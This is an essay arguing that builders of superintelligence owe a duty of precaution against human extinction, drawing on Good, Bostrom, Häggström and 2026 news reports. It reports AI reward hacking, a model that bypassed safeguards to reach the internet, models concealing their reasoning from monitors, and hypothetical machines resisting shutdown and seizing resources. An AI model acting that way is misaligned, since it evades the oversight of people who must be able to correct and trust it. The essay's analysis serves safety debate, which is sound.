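# The duty of those who build superintelligence to ensure that it does not cause human extinction

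## What superintelligence is, and why success rather than failure is the danger

A superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work, from science and engineering to planning and persuasion. Several of the world's richest companies are trying to build one. Since at least 1959, people who study the idea have warned that such a machine could cause human extinction. People who create a risk for others have a moral duty of precaution, which requires them to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before they act, or else not to act. If superintelligence might kill everyone, this duty would require its builders to take adequate precautions first or not build it.

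"Builder" covers anyone who decides on, directs or carries out the creation of such a machine, including a company, its leaders and its researchers. "Extinction" is narrower than "existential catastrophe", which philosophers use for any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, including a future where people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them.

The idea of superintelligence is much older than the companies trying to build it. Irving John Good, a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, gave the classic definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965): a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The range of a machine's abilities matters as much as their level. A chess program beats every human at chess and threatens nobody, because chess is all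 it can do. A machine that fits Good's definition would also surpass people at making money, breaking into computers, reading other people's intentions and designing machines.

### Success and misalignment

When a bridge kills people, it has usually failed to do what its engineers designed it to do, so improvements such as thicker cables or deeper foundations tend to make it safer too. Improving a superintelligence's abilities may not make it safer. If its builders fail, they have a machine weaker than they hoped for, which can do only limited harm, but if they succeed, they have one that can outthink anyone who might try to stop it. What happens then depends on the machine's goals.

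Success here means only that the machine reaches the capability its builders aimed at, whether or not it then does what they would want. A machine is misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its builders meant it to have. Builders want a machine that is capable and has the right goals, but they can get the first without the second. It would be fair to call that outcome a failure too, since nobody set out to make a misaligned machine, but the difference is only one of terminology.

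Current training methods already show how this can happen. In reinforcement learning, a model (a trained AI system) works by trial and error and receives a reward when it completes a task. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes researchers' worry that as models become more capable, they may also get better at exploiting the reward, for instance by bypassing a safety restriction when that raises the score. The model is then rewarded even though it hasn't done the task the way its builders wanted. Making the model more capable does not fix this problem, and a more capable model may find such exploits sooner.

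According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wrote in November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, because people cannot challenge decisions they do not understand. Loss of control is different from extinction, though. A machine that shared its builders' good intentions would have no reason to kill anyone, so the case for extinction depends mainly on misalignment.

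### The intelligence explosion

In his best-known argument, Good supposes that people build an ultraintelligent machine, one that surpasses every human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine could design a better machine than any human could. The new machine, being a better designer, could design a still better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". It would leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. Researchers now usually call the process recursive self-improvement.

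Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that an intelligence explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Good's argument shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not that the improvements would come quickly or keep coming. Suppose the first machine takes time T to design its successor, and each later generation takes r times as long as the one before. All the generations together then take T(1 + r + r² + …), which adds up to T/(1 − r) whenever r is less than one. If T is twelve months and r is one half, the series runs 12 + 6 + 3 + … and never passes 24 months, so the machines would reach whatever limit physics sets within two years. If r is 0.95, the same sum comes to twenty years. If r is one, every generation takes a year,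 and there is steady progress but no explosion. Better designers push r down. It goes up if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the work includes steps that greater intelligence cannot speed up, such as building a chip factory. When Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he was in effect assuming that r is well below one.

Nobody has measured r, but there is some evidence on the speed of AI development. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In November 2026 it concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Researchers estimate that the use of AI in research and development could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according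 to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). The acceleration could be the early effect of an r below one or a one-off gain from handing routine programming to machines, and a single year of data cannot separate the two. METR also found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic redacted much of the report, so the result is hard for outsiders to check.

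Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) notes that the leading builders in late 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are spending heavily on more capable systems. Jackson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’*, reported that Meta and OpenAI had openly made superintelligence a goal by the middle of 2025. None of the four has announced a machine that builds its own successors, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that models could become "capable of it in the near future", according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. In August Anthropic's model Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI the average researcher now directs AI agents (programs that carry out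 tasks by themselves) whose daily work equals almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Both figures appear in a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute to the prime minister, and Inc. Russia (2026) cautions that much of the letter's data comes from the developers' own estimates. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the remaining gaps were no longer intelligence but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of fully unconstrained self-improvement. Wang was reacting to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge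 had produced with Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had already arrived, while the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams quotes, sees no risk of its coming at all. Musk's claim goes beyond the evidence, because a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and success in mathematics is weak evidence about fields where such checks are impossible. But the proof also makes it much harder than it was a year ago to defend the view that superintelligence will never come.

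### Goals and the reasons they create

Two claims connect capability with danger. In both, "goal" means whatever outcome a machine's behaviour steers towards, and neither claim requires the machine to have feelings.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to an end, and that skill does not determine the end. If a programmer reverses one sign in a strong chess program, so that it scores lost positions as good ones, the program will play to lose as skillfully as it used to play to win.

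A superintelligence could know exactly what its builders meant and still pursue something else. Some people find this hard to accept because they expect a truly intelligent being to work out what is right and then do it. It might work out what is right, but that knowledge would not necessarily make it act accordingly. A good swindler, for example, clearly understands what his victims want without wanting it for them.

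A better objection is that the orthogonality thesis concerns which goals are possible, while the risk of extinction depends on which are likely. Builders train models on an enormous body of human writing and then reward behaviour they approve of, which may well produce goals close to human ones. The thesis cannot rule that out, but it does mean that builders cannot count on intelligence alone to produce good goals and must rely on training. The models that exploit their rewards are a reason to doubt that training is reliable enough.

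The other claim is that most goals, including harmless ones, give a machine reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested the example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. More computers would improve its chances, so it has a reason to acquire them, along with the electricity, money and land to run them. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or giving it a different goal, since either could leave the question unsettled. It needs no malice, or wish to live for its own sake, to act this way. A capable enough machine might kill people because they compete with it for land and electricity, or because they could switch it off. It might also kill them unintentionally, as farmers have wiped out species by ploughing up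 their habitat.

Finding a proof would not necessarily end this. After Alpöge released his, which runs to some 17 million lines of computer code, volunteers spent about a day running it through several independent proof-checking programs, and two organisations then certified it as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They stopped there because they had other things to do, although one more checker would have made the result very slightly more certain. A machine that cares only about being right about the Riemann hypothesis would run that checker and then another, and would have a use for every computer it could get.

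The real proof did no such harm, but this does not refute Minsky's example, because the circumstances were different. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude was working with a mathematician who, by his own account, steered the project towards a promising approach. Nobody had given Claude an open-ended goal of the kind Minsky imagined, and it had no means of taking over the world's computers. These differences show the limits of the claim. A machine has strong reasons to gather resources if it plans far ahead and its goal can always be served a little better, but weak reasons if it does an hour's work and halts. A machine that could not win a struggle with people also has little to gain from starting one, since its best route to almost any goal is to be useful to them. That changes as its capability grows, and success at the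 same goal that made it a good assistant can become lethal.

Existing systems show small signs of this pattern. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A single incident cannot establish a general tendency, but this one fits the claim, because internet access would help with nearly any task a machine might have.

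### Why a first failure might allow no second attempt

Engineers learned to build good bridges partly by studying the ones that fell down. Investigators found the cause in the wreckage, and the next designer avoided it. This works only if people survive the failure and the failed object stays put while they examine it. A misaligned superintelligence might meet neither condition. If it killed everyone, no one would be left to learn from the failure. Even if people survived, it would have a reason to resist correction, would be more capable than the people trying to correct it, and could copy itself to computers they do not control.

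The obvious safeguard, testing before release, helps less than one might hope. Suppose a machine's goals differ from its builders', and it can predict that they will retrain it if they notice. Then it has a reason to behave well for as long as they can retrain it, and the builders would see the same spotless test record as they would from an aligned machine. Business Standard reported that unnamed sources had told the news site Axios that some advanced internal models already show signs of concealing their reasoning, or of giving misleading explanations that satisfy the people who monitor them. Anonymous testimony deserves caution, but the behaviour it describes is the kind that would make testing least trustworthy.

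In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the builders of superintelligence to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but has no idea where the edge is. He argues that the driver should stop the car. Whether or not one accepts that conclusion, the comparison is apt in that the driver cannot find the edge by going over it once and doing better next time.

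One objection is that nobody will build superintelligence in a single leap. Altman argued in 2023 for releasing increasingly capable systems gradually, so that society could adapt, and many minor accidents with weaker machines might teach builders what they need to know. This helps only if the lessons carry over to stronger machines. The first machine able to overpower humanity will be more capable than any its builders have practised on, and an intelligence explosion would leave them little time to learn from harmless mistakes before making a fatal one. According to Inc. Russia, the AI Security Institute's letter warned that researchers have no reliable evidence that existing safety mechanisms will keep more powerful systems under control. The letter also said that once AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to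 other AI systems, and the errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

The institute admits that it does not know when or by how much development will speed up, and it lists shortages of computing power and training data among the things that could slow progress. The builders may get many attempts at alignment if progress is slow and misalignment appears early, in machines too weak to do much damage, but they cannot currently show that either condition holds.

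## The argument for the duty, premise by premise

Builders may think they have a right to make a first attempt at alignment even if they cannot show that they would get a second. Whether they have that right depends partly on what it means to call them responsible.

Suppose a gas fitter leaves a joint loose, the tenant lights the stove, and the house explodes. Both helped to cause the explosion, so both bear causal responsibility. Only the fitter bears moral responsibility, because he could have known about the leak and prevented it. He also had a role responsibility, because checking joints is part of a gas fitter's job. Legal responsibility is whatever a court would assign, and it might fall on the fitter's employer, even though the employer did not work on the joint.

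The duty of precaution is a forward-looking moral responsibility. It concerns what the builders of superintelligence owe people before any harm occurs, just as a fitter owes a tenant safe work before he leaves. Blame is assigned only afterwards, and human extinction would leave no one to assign it.

Whether anyone should build a superintelligence is a separate question from what builders owe to others if they do. A company might test and monitor its machine better than any rival and still have been wrong to start, just as a surgeon can operate with great skill on a patient who should never have had the operation.

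Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, gives an unusual answer to both questions. He thinks the danger comes from general intelligence itself, so even a well-aligned machine would inherit it. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans, after roughly 300,000 years, already face threats they created. He concludes that the creators of a new intelligent being have a duty of caution and must also ensure the conditions in which it can flourish. One species is far too small a sample to show that intelligence tends to destroy the species that have it. But Klotz is right that builders might owe something to the machine as well as to the people it endangers. The argument below covers only what they owe to those people.

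### The argument and the taxi driver

The argument has four premises:

1. If builders succeed in making a superintelligence, it could cause human extinction.
2. Whoever creates a grave risk for others must first reduce it to an acceptable level, or else not act.
3. Builders can foresee this risk, and their choices affect how large it is.
4. Nobody can repair extinction or compensate for it afterwards.

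Therefore builders must take adequate precautions beforehand, or not build.

"Could" here has to mean that the chance of extinction is large enough to matter morally, not just that extinction is possible. Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, just as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. Nobody concludes that crossing streets is wrong. The argument does not need extinction to be likely, and it does not accuse builders of wanting it.

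Premise 3 applies the general principle to the builders. It is needed because a person who could not have known about a risk, or could do nothing about it, has not failed in any duty. Premise 4 rules out going ahead and paying for the damage afterwards, which people often accept in ordinary life. A landowner whose digging cracks a neighbour's wall, for example, can pay to mend it. Extinction would leave nobody to make or receive a payment, so the builders must fulfil whatever duty they have in advance.

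Häggström tests the principle with an imagined taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Almost anyone would refuse, and a rough calculation shows why. If each of the four people in the car has forty years left to live, the jump would save them twenty minutes in total, but their combined expected loss would be 1.6 years of life, or about 840,000 minutes.

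Häggström compared the driver with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was about to release OpenAI's model GPT-5. He lists several differences between the two cases and thinks they all make Altman's obligation to hold back stronger than the driver's. The driver knows the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. People could also gain or lose much more from AI. The driver asks his passengers, while Altman has asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

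The lack of consent counts against the builders, although it is hard to say what form consent could take among eight billion people. It is less clear that the other differences do. If nobody knows the odds, the risk might be well below 1%, so ignorance strengthens the obligation only if it counts against the person who wants to take the risk. The larger stakes include larger possible benefits as well as larger harms. The taxi case is easy because five minutes is a trivial gain. If one of the passengers were having a heart attack, the jump might be worth considering, and people who expect superintelligence to cure diseases think humanity is in that position. The taxi case establishes only that a person may not impose a serious risk of death on others for a small benefit, however sincerely he wants to help them.

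OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month, and it did not cause human extinction. That doesn't show the decision was justified, just as a safe landing wouldn't show that the driver's choice was justified. But the outcome suggests that the comparison suits some decisions better than others. GPT-5 was far short of superintelligence, and the risk from its release may have been tiny. The driver's choice looks more like the choice to build a machine that could overpower humanity.

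### How likely extinction is

Several people who have worked on AI safety at the leading companies and institutes have estimated the risk numerically. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* (2026) quotes both sentences and his admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, and Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that the estimate is his own, not the company's.

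Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a higher figure. He writes in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026) that he sees "about a 50% chance we all die" because of the development of AI smarter than humans. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told a conference in October that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026).

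These numbers do not measure quite the same thing. Hubinger gives a lower bound for ten years, and Irving sets no date. Irving's wording would also cover a war between people over AI, a different danger from misalignment.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply that such numbers rest on no special knowledge. In a 2024 essay, they argued that forecasters of extinction have no past cases to count, as insurers do, and no tested theory from which to calculate the probability, so they must rely on personal judgement. People who know how to train a model don't necessarily know how likely a far more capable one is to kill everybody, and they have no record of correct predictions about extinction that others could use to judge their estimates.

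The estimates vary widely, which supports this reply. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study in which superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and other experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%. Irving's figure is more than a hundred times higher. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom the newspaper interviewed, suspects the lower figure is closer to the truth, but concludes mainly that predictions "are all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks some people who talk about extinction may be doing so partly as marketing.

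The warnings of people who have left the companies are hard to explain as marketing. Selection is a more serious worry, since people who fear AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom spoke openly of extinction. Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that they are not a representative sample, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The same article describes a broader survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which 1,489 people answered a question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18%. Only about a tenth of the people the group contacted responded. The question also covered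 futures in which humans survive, so the respondents' estimates for extinction alone must be lower.

According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving doesn't claim that his 50% figure is precise, and he argues that a superintelligence would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people to act for it, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AI agents. He adds that companies deliberately train models for similar skills. Outsiders can test whether models are getting better at each of the four, even if nobody can test the 50% figure.

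If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, builders who call the risk small have no more basis for saying 0.38% than others have for saying 50%. A hunter who hears something move in a bush and cannot tell whether it is a deer or a child must not shoot, even though he has no reliable probability for either. He has a specific reason to think a person might be there, and he can wait until he knows more. Likewise, the duty of precaution can apply without a number if there is a specific reason to think the machine might be lethal. The four skills, together with the reasons most goals give a machine to use them, are such a reason.

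The forecasters' low estimate is not very comforting even if we trust it. A 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 30 million deaths on average. Häggström thinks such calculations deserve serious weight but doesn't treat them as decisive, because multiplying very small probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd results.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Häggström puts the burden of proof on the builders. He wants them to demonstrate convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. They would therefore have to wait while the evidence is unclear, whereas they could go ahead if critics had to prove that the machine is dangerous.

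There are good reasons for this. The builders create the risk, and they have the data, machines and staff needed to investigate it. The two possible mistakes are also very unequal. If people wrongly delay a safe machine, they lose any benefits it would have brought in the meantime but can still build it later, whereas nobody can correct the mistake of building one that causes human extinction.

A common objection is that nobody can prove anything completely safe, so this rule would have stopped vaccines, trains and electricity. That would be true if merely imagining a disaster were enough to trigger the rule. Under a more reasonable version, critics first have to show that the danger is credible, by describing how it would come about and giving some evidence for the steps. The builders then have to show that the risk is acceptably small, but not that it is zero. The threshold for a credible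 danger is therefore very important, and people who find the case for misalignment weak will say that critics haven't reached it.

The builders of the first atomic bombs, in the Manhattan Project, accepted the burden and then judged their own case. Some of the project's physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them found this very unlikely, but in their report, finished after the first test in July 1945, they still called further work on the subject "highly desirable". Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's technical report on its model GPT-4. The company wrote in 2023 that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, said that more research was necessary, and released it. Both predictions were apparently correct, but in both cases the people who wanted to go ahead also decided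 that the evidence was good enough.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reverse the burden in the reasoning itself. They ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive extremely powerful AI or avoid it altogether, whereas most writers assume that humanity will survive and ask what could go wrong. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh credits this reversal with giving a better division of the possibilities. In one story, scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. In another, humanity bans the research. In the other two, AI does become that powerful, but people either align it or can reliably detect and disable misaligned systems.

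Builders can hardly appeal to the stories in which nobody builds superintelligence, because they are trying to build it. They are left with alignment and oversight, and they bear a heavy burden of proof on both. The philosopher Leonard Dung has suggested another possibility, in which many superintelligent machines exist and the aligned ones restrain the rest. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this addition and concede that such a list can only give an upper limit on the risk, since humanity might survive in a way nobody has thought of. But builders do not meet their burden of proof by pointing out that such a way may exist.

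Vredenburgh raises a different difficulty. The precautionary principle, as she states it, forbids choices that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm. If the risk from AI builds up gradually, each year of development may add too little risk to violate the principle, and builders could reach disaster through a series of permissible steps. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that each year's work also makes later work more likely, because society comes to depend on AI and finds it harder to stop, so builders should count that effect as part of the year's risk. They also argue that a risk that keeps growing must pass the permitted level at some point, even if nobody can say exactly when. This is correct in theory, but a limit that nobody can locate is difficult to obey, so builders have a reason to stop well before they think they have reached it.

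### Whether safety measures could make things worse

The duty requires builders to reduce the risk before they act, which assumes that precautions reduce it. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that some safety measures would increase it.

The argument uses the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks an onlooker for chalk to help her climb. The chalk would get her higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. A fall from her current height would break a few bones, but she might die if she fell from higher up, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

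The corresponding argument about AI starts from the claim that a serious failure, roughly an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen sooner or later. The more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result. Safety measures postpone the first failure, and AI keeps getting more powerful in the meantime. So if people should not do what they expect to make things worse, they should not provide safety measures.

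For example, suppose an AI system has a probability p of failing in any given year, and the damage from a failure starts at D and grows by 10% a year. The chance that the first failure comes in year n is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and the damage is then D × 1.1ⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying these and summing over all years gives an expected damage from the first failure of pD/(1 − 1.1(1 − p)), as long as 1.1(1 − p) is less than one. With p at 20%, this is about 1.7D. If better safety measures halve p to 10%, the expected damage rises to 10D, six times as much.

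In the same calculation, halving p also doubles the average wait for a failure, from five years to ten, and the argument leaves out the value of those extra years to the people who live through them. Damage also has a maximum if it is measured in human deaths. Once a machine can kill everyone, a later failure kills no larger a share of humanity than an earlier one, so delay is mostly a gain. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne acknowledge that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only until a failure could cause that maximum. They doubt that the damage from AI has one, because a machine might also enslave or torture people.

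The certainty of failure is the easiest assumption to attack. If the yearly risk starts at 10% and safety research halves it every year, the chance of never having a failure is about 81%. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety can improve so quickly, because every safeguard depends on fallible people who write the rules and the code. Near-perfect safety also requires increasingly precise control, while causing damage requires no precision. Even if the machine helps to make itself safe, a brief period in which its power to harm exceeds the safeguards could be enough for a catastrophe. These are reasons to doubt that failure is avoidable, but they fall well short of showing that it is certain. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety*, one reader asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion by treating failure as inevitable.

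Another weakness is that the argument depends on judging everything by the first failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne themselves describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack will be the one on the town, which is fifteen times larger, yet saving the village is obviously right. They reply that AI is a less clear case, because a small disaster might frighten people into preventing a larger one, and because safer products attract money that speeds up the development of dangerous ones. These effects are possible, but they don't follow from the story of the climber, and somebody would have to measure them.

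Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne concede that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, even though the climber would climb higher. The handles make a fall less likely, and she can also grab them to slow herself if she does fall. This concession is the most useful part of the paper for the duty of precaution, because builders can ask of any precaution whether it is more like the chalk or the handles. Training that makes a model behave well enough to sell, but leaves its hidden goals unchanged, is like the chalk. A limit on what the machine can reach or do if its training has failed is more like the handles.

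Another reader in the same discussion objected that Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne overlook the main measure that safety advocates such as Eliezer Yudkowsky propose, which is to pause or halt development. The paper's argument does not count against a pause, because the machine does not become more powerful while the pause lasts. The paper even lists a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies that its conclusion might support. So even if the argument succeeds, builders still have the duty. They would have fewer ways of making the risk acceptable, and would more often have to choose not to build.

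### Responsibility divided among many people

The leaders of the main companies cannot claim they did not foresee the risk. In 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10 to 25%. Both men and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, signed an open letter that year about extinction from AI. Häggström, who collects these statements, also discusses why the leaders continue anyway. One reason is the thought that someone else would build superintelligence if they did not, but he stresses that explaining behaviour is different from excusing it.

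The premise that any one person can affect the risk is less obvious. A large AI model is the work of hundreds or thousands of people, and most of them could truthfully say that it would have appeared at almost the same time without them. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. If having only a small effect removed a person's responsibility, a thousand people could together do something terrible without any of them doing wrong, which is hard to believe. One solution is to place the duty on the group. A company can decide to stop development even though no single programmer can, and the people who make its decisions bear the largest share of the duty because their choices make the largest difference. Everyone else still has a duty in proportion to their influence, which might mean refusing a task, warning the public or resigning.

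In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate how responsible each of seven groups was for addressing 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 to 3 for responsibility but 4 to 5 for vulnerability.

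The answers are weaker evidence about extinction than they seem. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a financial loss of that size would be nowhere near the end of humanity. The experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are, and 12% if they take cost-effective measures. The ratings of responsibility also combine who ought to act, who is able to act, and whose conduct contributes to the harm, so a high score for developers might reflect moral responsibility, technical competence or causal responsibility.

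Even so, the result fits premise 3 quite well, since that premise requires ability and influence. It also counts against developers passing the whole duty to governments, or governments leaving it to developers. When two groups share a duty, each still has to do its part if the other fails.

Saeri and colleagues point out that the people most responsible for the risks are not the most exposed to them, and so have too little reason to be careful. Extinction should be an exception, because the builders would die too, but Véliz suspects that executives with fortunes and bunkers overestimate their own safety. A builder who sees the danger clearly may still accept it for a share of the profits or glory, which most of the other people at risk will never receive.

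The study treats developers as a single group and leaves open what their employees should do. Jacob Coxon chose to resign from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities from enormous amounts of text. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives". According to Outlook India, he thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what the technology could do, while those at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to build it first because nobody else would act responsibly. He wanted companies to coordinate and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, as Attack of the Fanboy's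 *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* (2026) reports.

Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger, but he stayed at Anthropic, which he wrote that he believed was "trying its best". That may well be true, but it only addresses what a builder owes if it builds. Coxon had asked whether anyone should be building superintelligence at all, and a company can try its best at something it shouldn't be doing.

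There are better reasons for staying. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high. He told Palisade in an interview that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. A researcher who looks for hidden goals in a model can give this reason with some plausibility, but a researcher in pretraining, as Coxon was, makes models more capable and can give it only indirectly. Even safety work may help a company to continue when it would otherwise have to stop. Employees who rely on Nanda's reason should therefore ask what their company would do without their work, and they should be wary of their own answer because their salary depends on it. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told Palisade that people should be suspicious of her for that reason.

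Jeffrey Ladish, whom Palisade also interviewed, left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. He and Nanda could both be right, since one person may do more good by working on a model's safety inside a company, and another by telling the public what the company is doing. Neither choice settles whether the company may go on building, because an employee's good reasons for staying do not reduce what the company owes everyone else.

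## Precautions proposed from 1959 to 1993: serviceable aims, off switches and confinement

Builders of superintelligence owe everyone else adequate precautions, and people have been proposing them for almost as long as they have discussed superintelligence. Between 1959 and 1993, the main proposals were to give the machine a harmless aim, keep control of its power switch, and isolate it from the world. Some of the best criticism of these ideas came from the same few people who proposed them.

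### An aim of serving people

Good's first proposal was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. It takes up one sentence at the end of his 1959 paper for IBM, which is mostly about artificial nerve cells, and he did not say how to do it. Earlier in the paper, he says that an organisation with an aim learns when it changes its procedures in the light of experience and so tends to get better at achieving that aim. This definition may explain why he saw no great difficulty. It implies that the aim stays the same however much the machine learns, so builders would only have to set it once. But a real machine might not keep its aim while it redesigns itself, or its builders might have chosen the wrong aim to begin with.

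He also wanted to gain time by simulating intelligence on ordinary computers. He thought a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was close to the critical size, so people might go very quickly from having no good machine to having a great many excellent ones. Simulation would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. Altman's argument for gradual release is similar, and both depend on the weaker systems not bringing the dangerous one closer. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half.

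Fiction had already explored where the aim of serving people might lead. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, includes Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines are directed to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. To carry out this directive, they interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists.

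Isaac Asimov wrote about rules instead of a single aim. His Three Laws of Robotics, introduced in the story *Runaround* (1942), forbid a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The robot must also obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the other laws. Many of Asimov's plots depend on the laws going wrong, though people sometimes quote them as a serious safety proposal. In *Runaround*, two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a pool that is dangerous to it. The robot was expensive, so its makers gave it an unusually strong drive to protect itself. At a certain distance from the pool, this drive balances the order, and the robot runs in circles until one of the men puts his own life in danger. In *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), machines that manage the world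 economy conclude that they must protect humanity as a whole, and they quietly remove their opponents from positions of influence.

These plots show that a short list of rules leaves open how much weight each rule gets and what counts as harm. If the builders don't decide these things, the machine will. The plots are not evidence about real machines, because an author can make any rule fail in a story.

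The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he considered machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people cannot intervene in time. He wrote that before starting such a machine, people had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

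He illustrated the point with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a consolation payment after his son dies in a factory. His more realistic example was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Its builders would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

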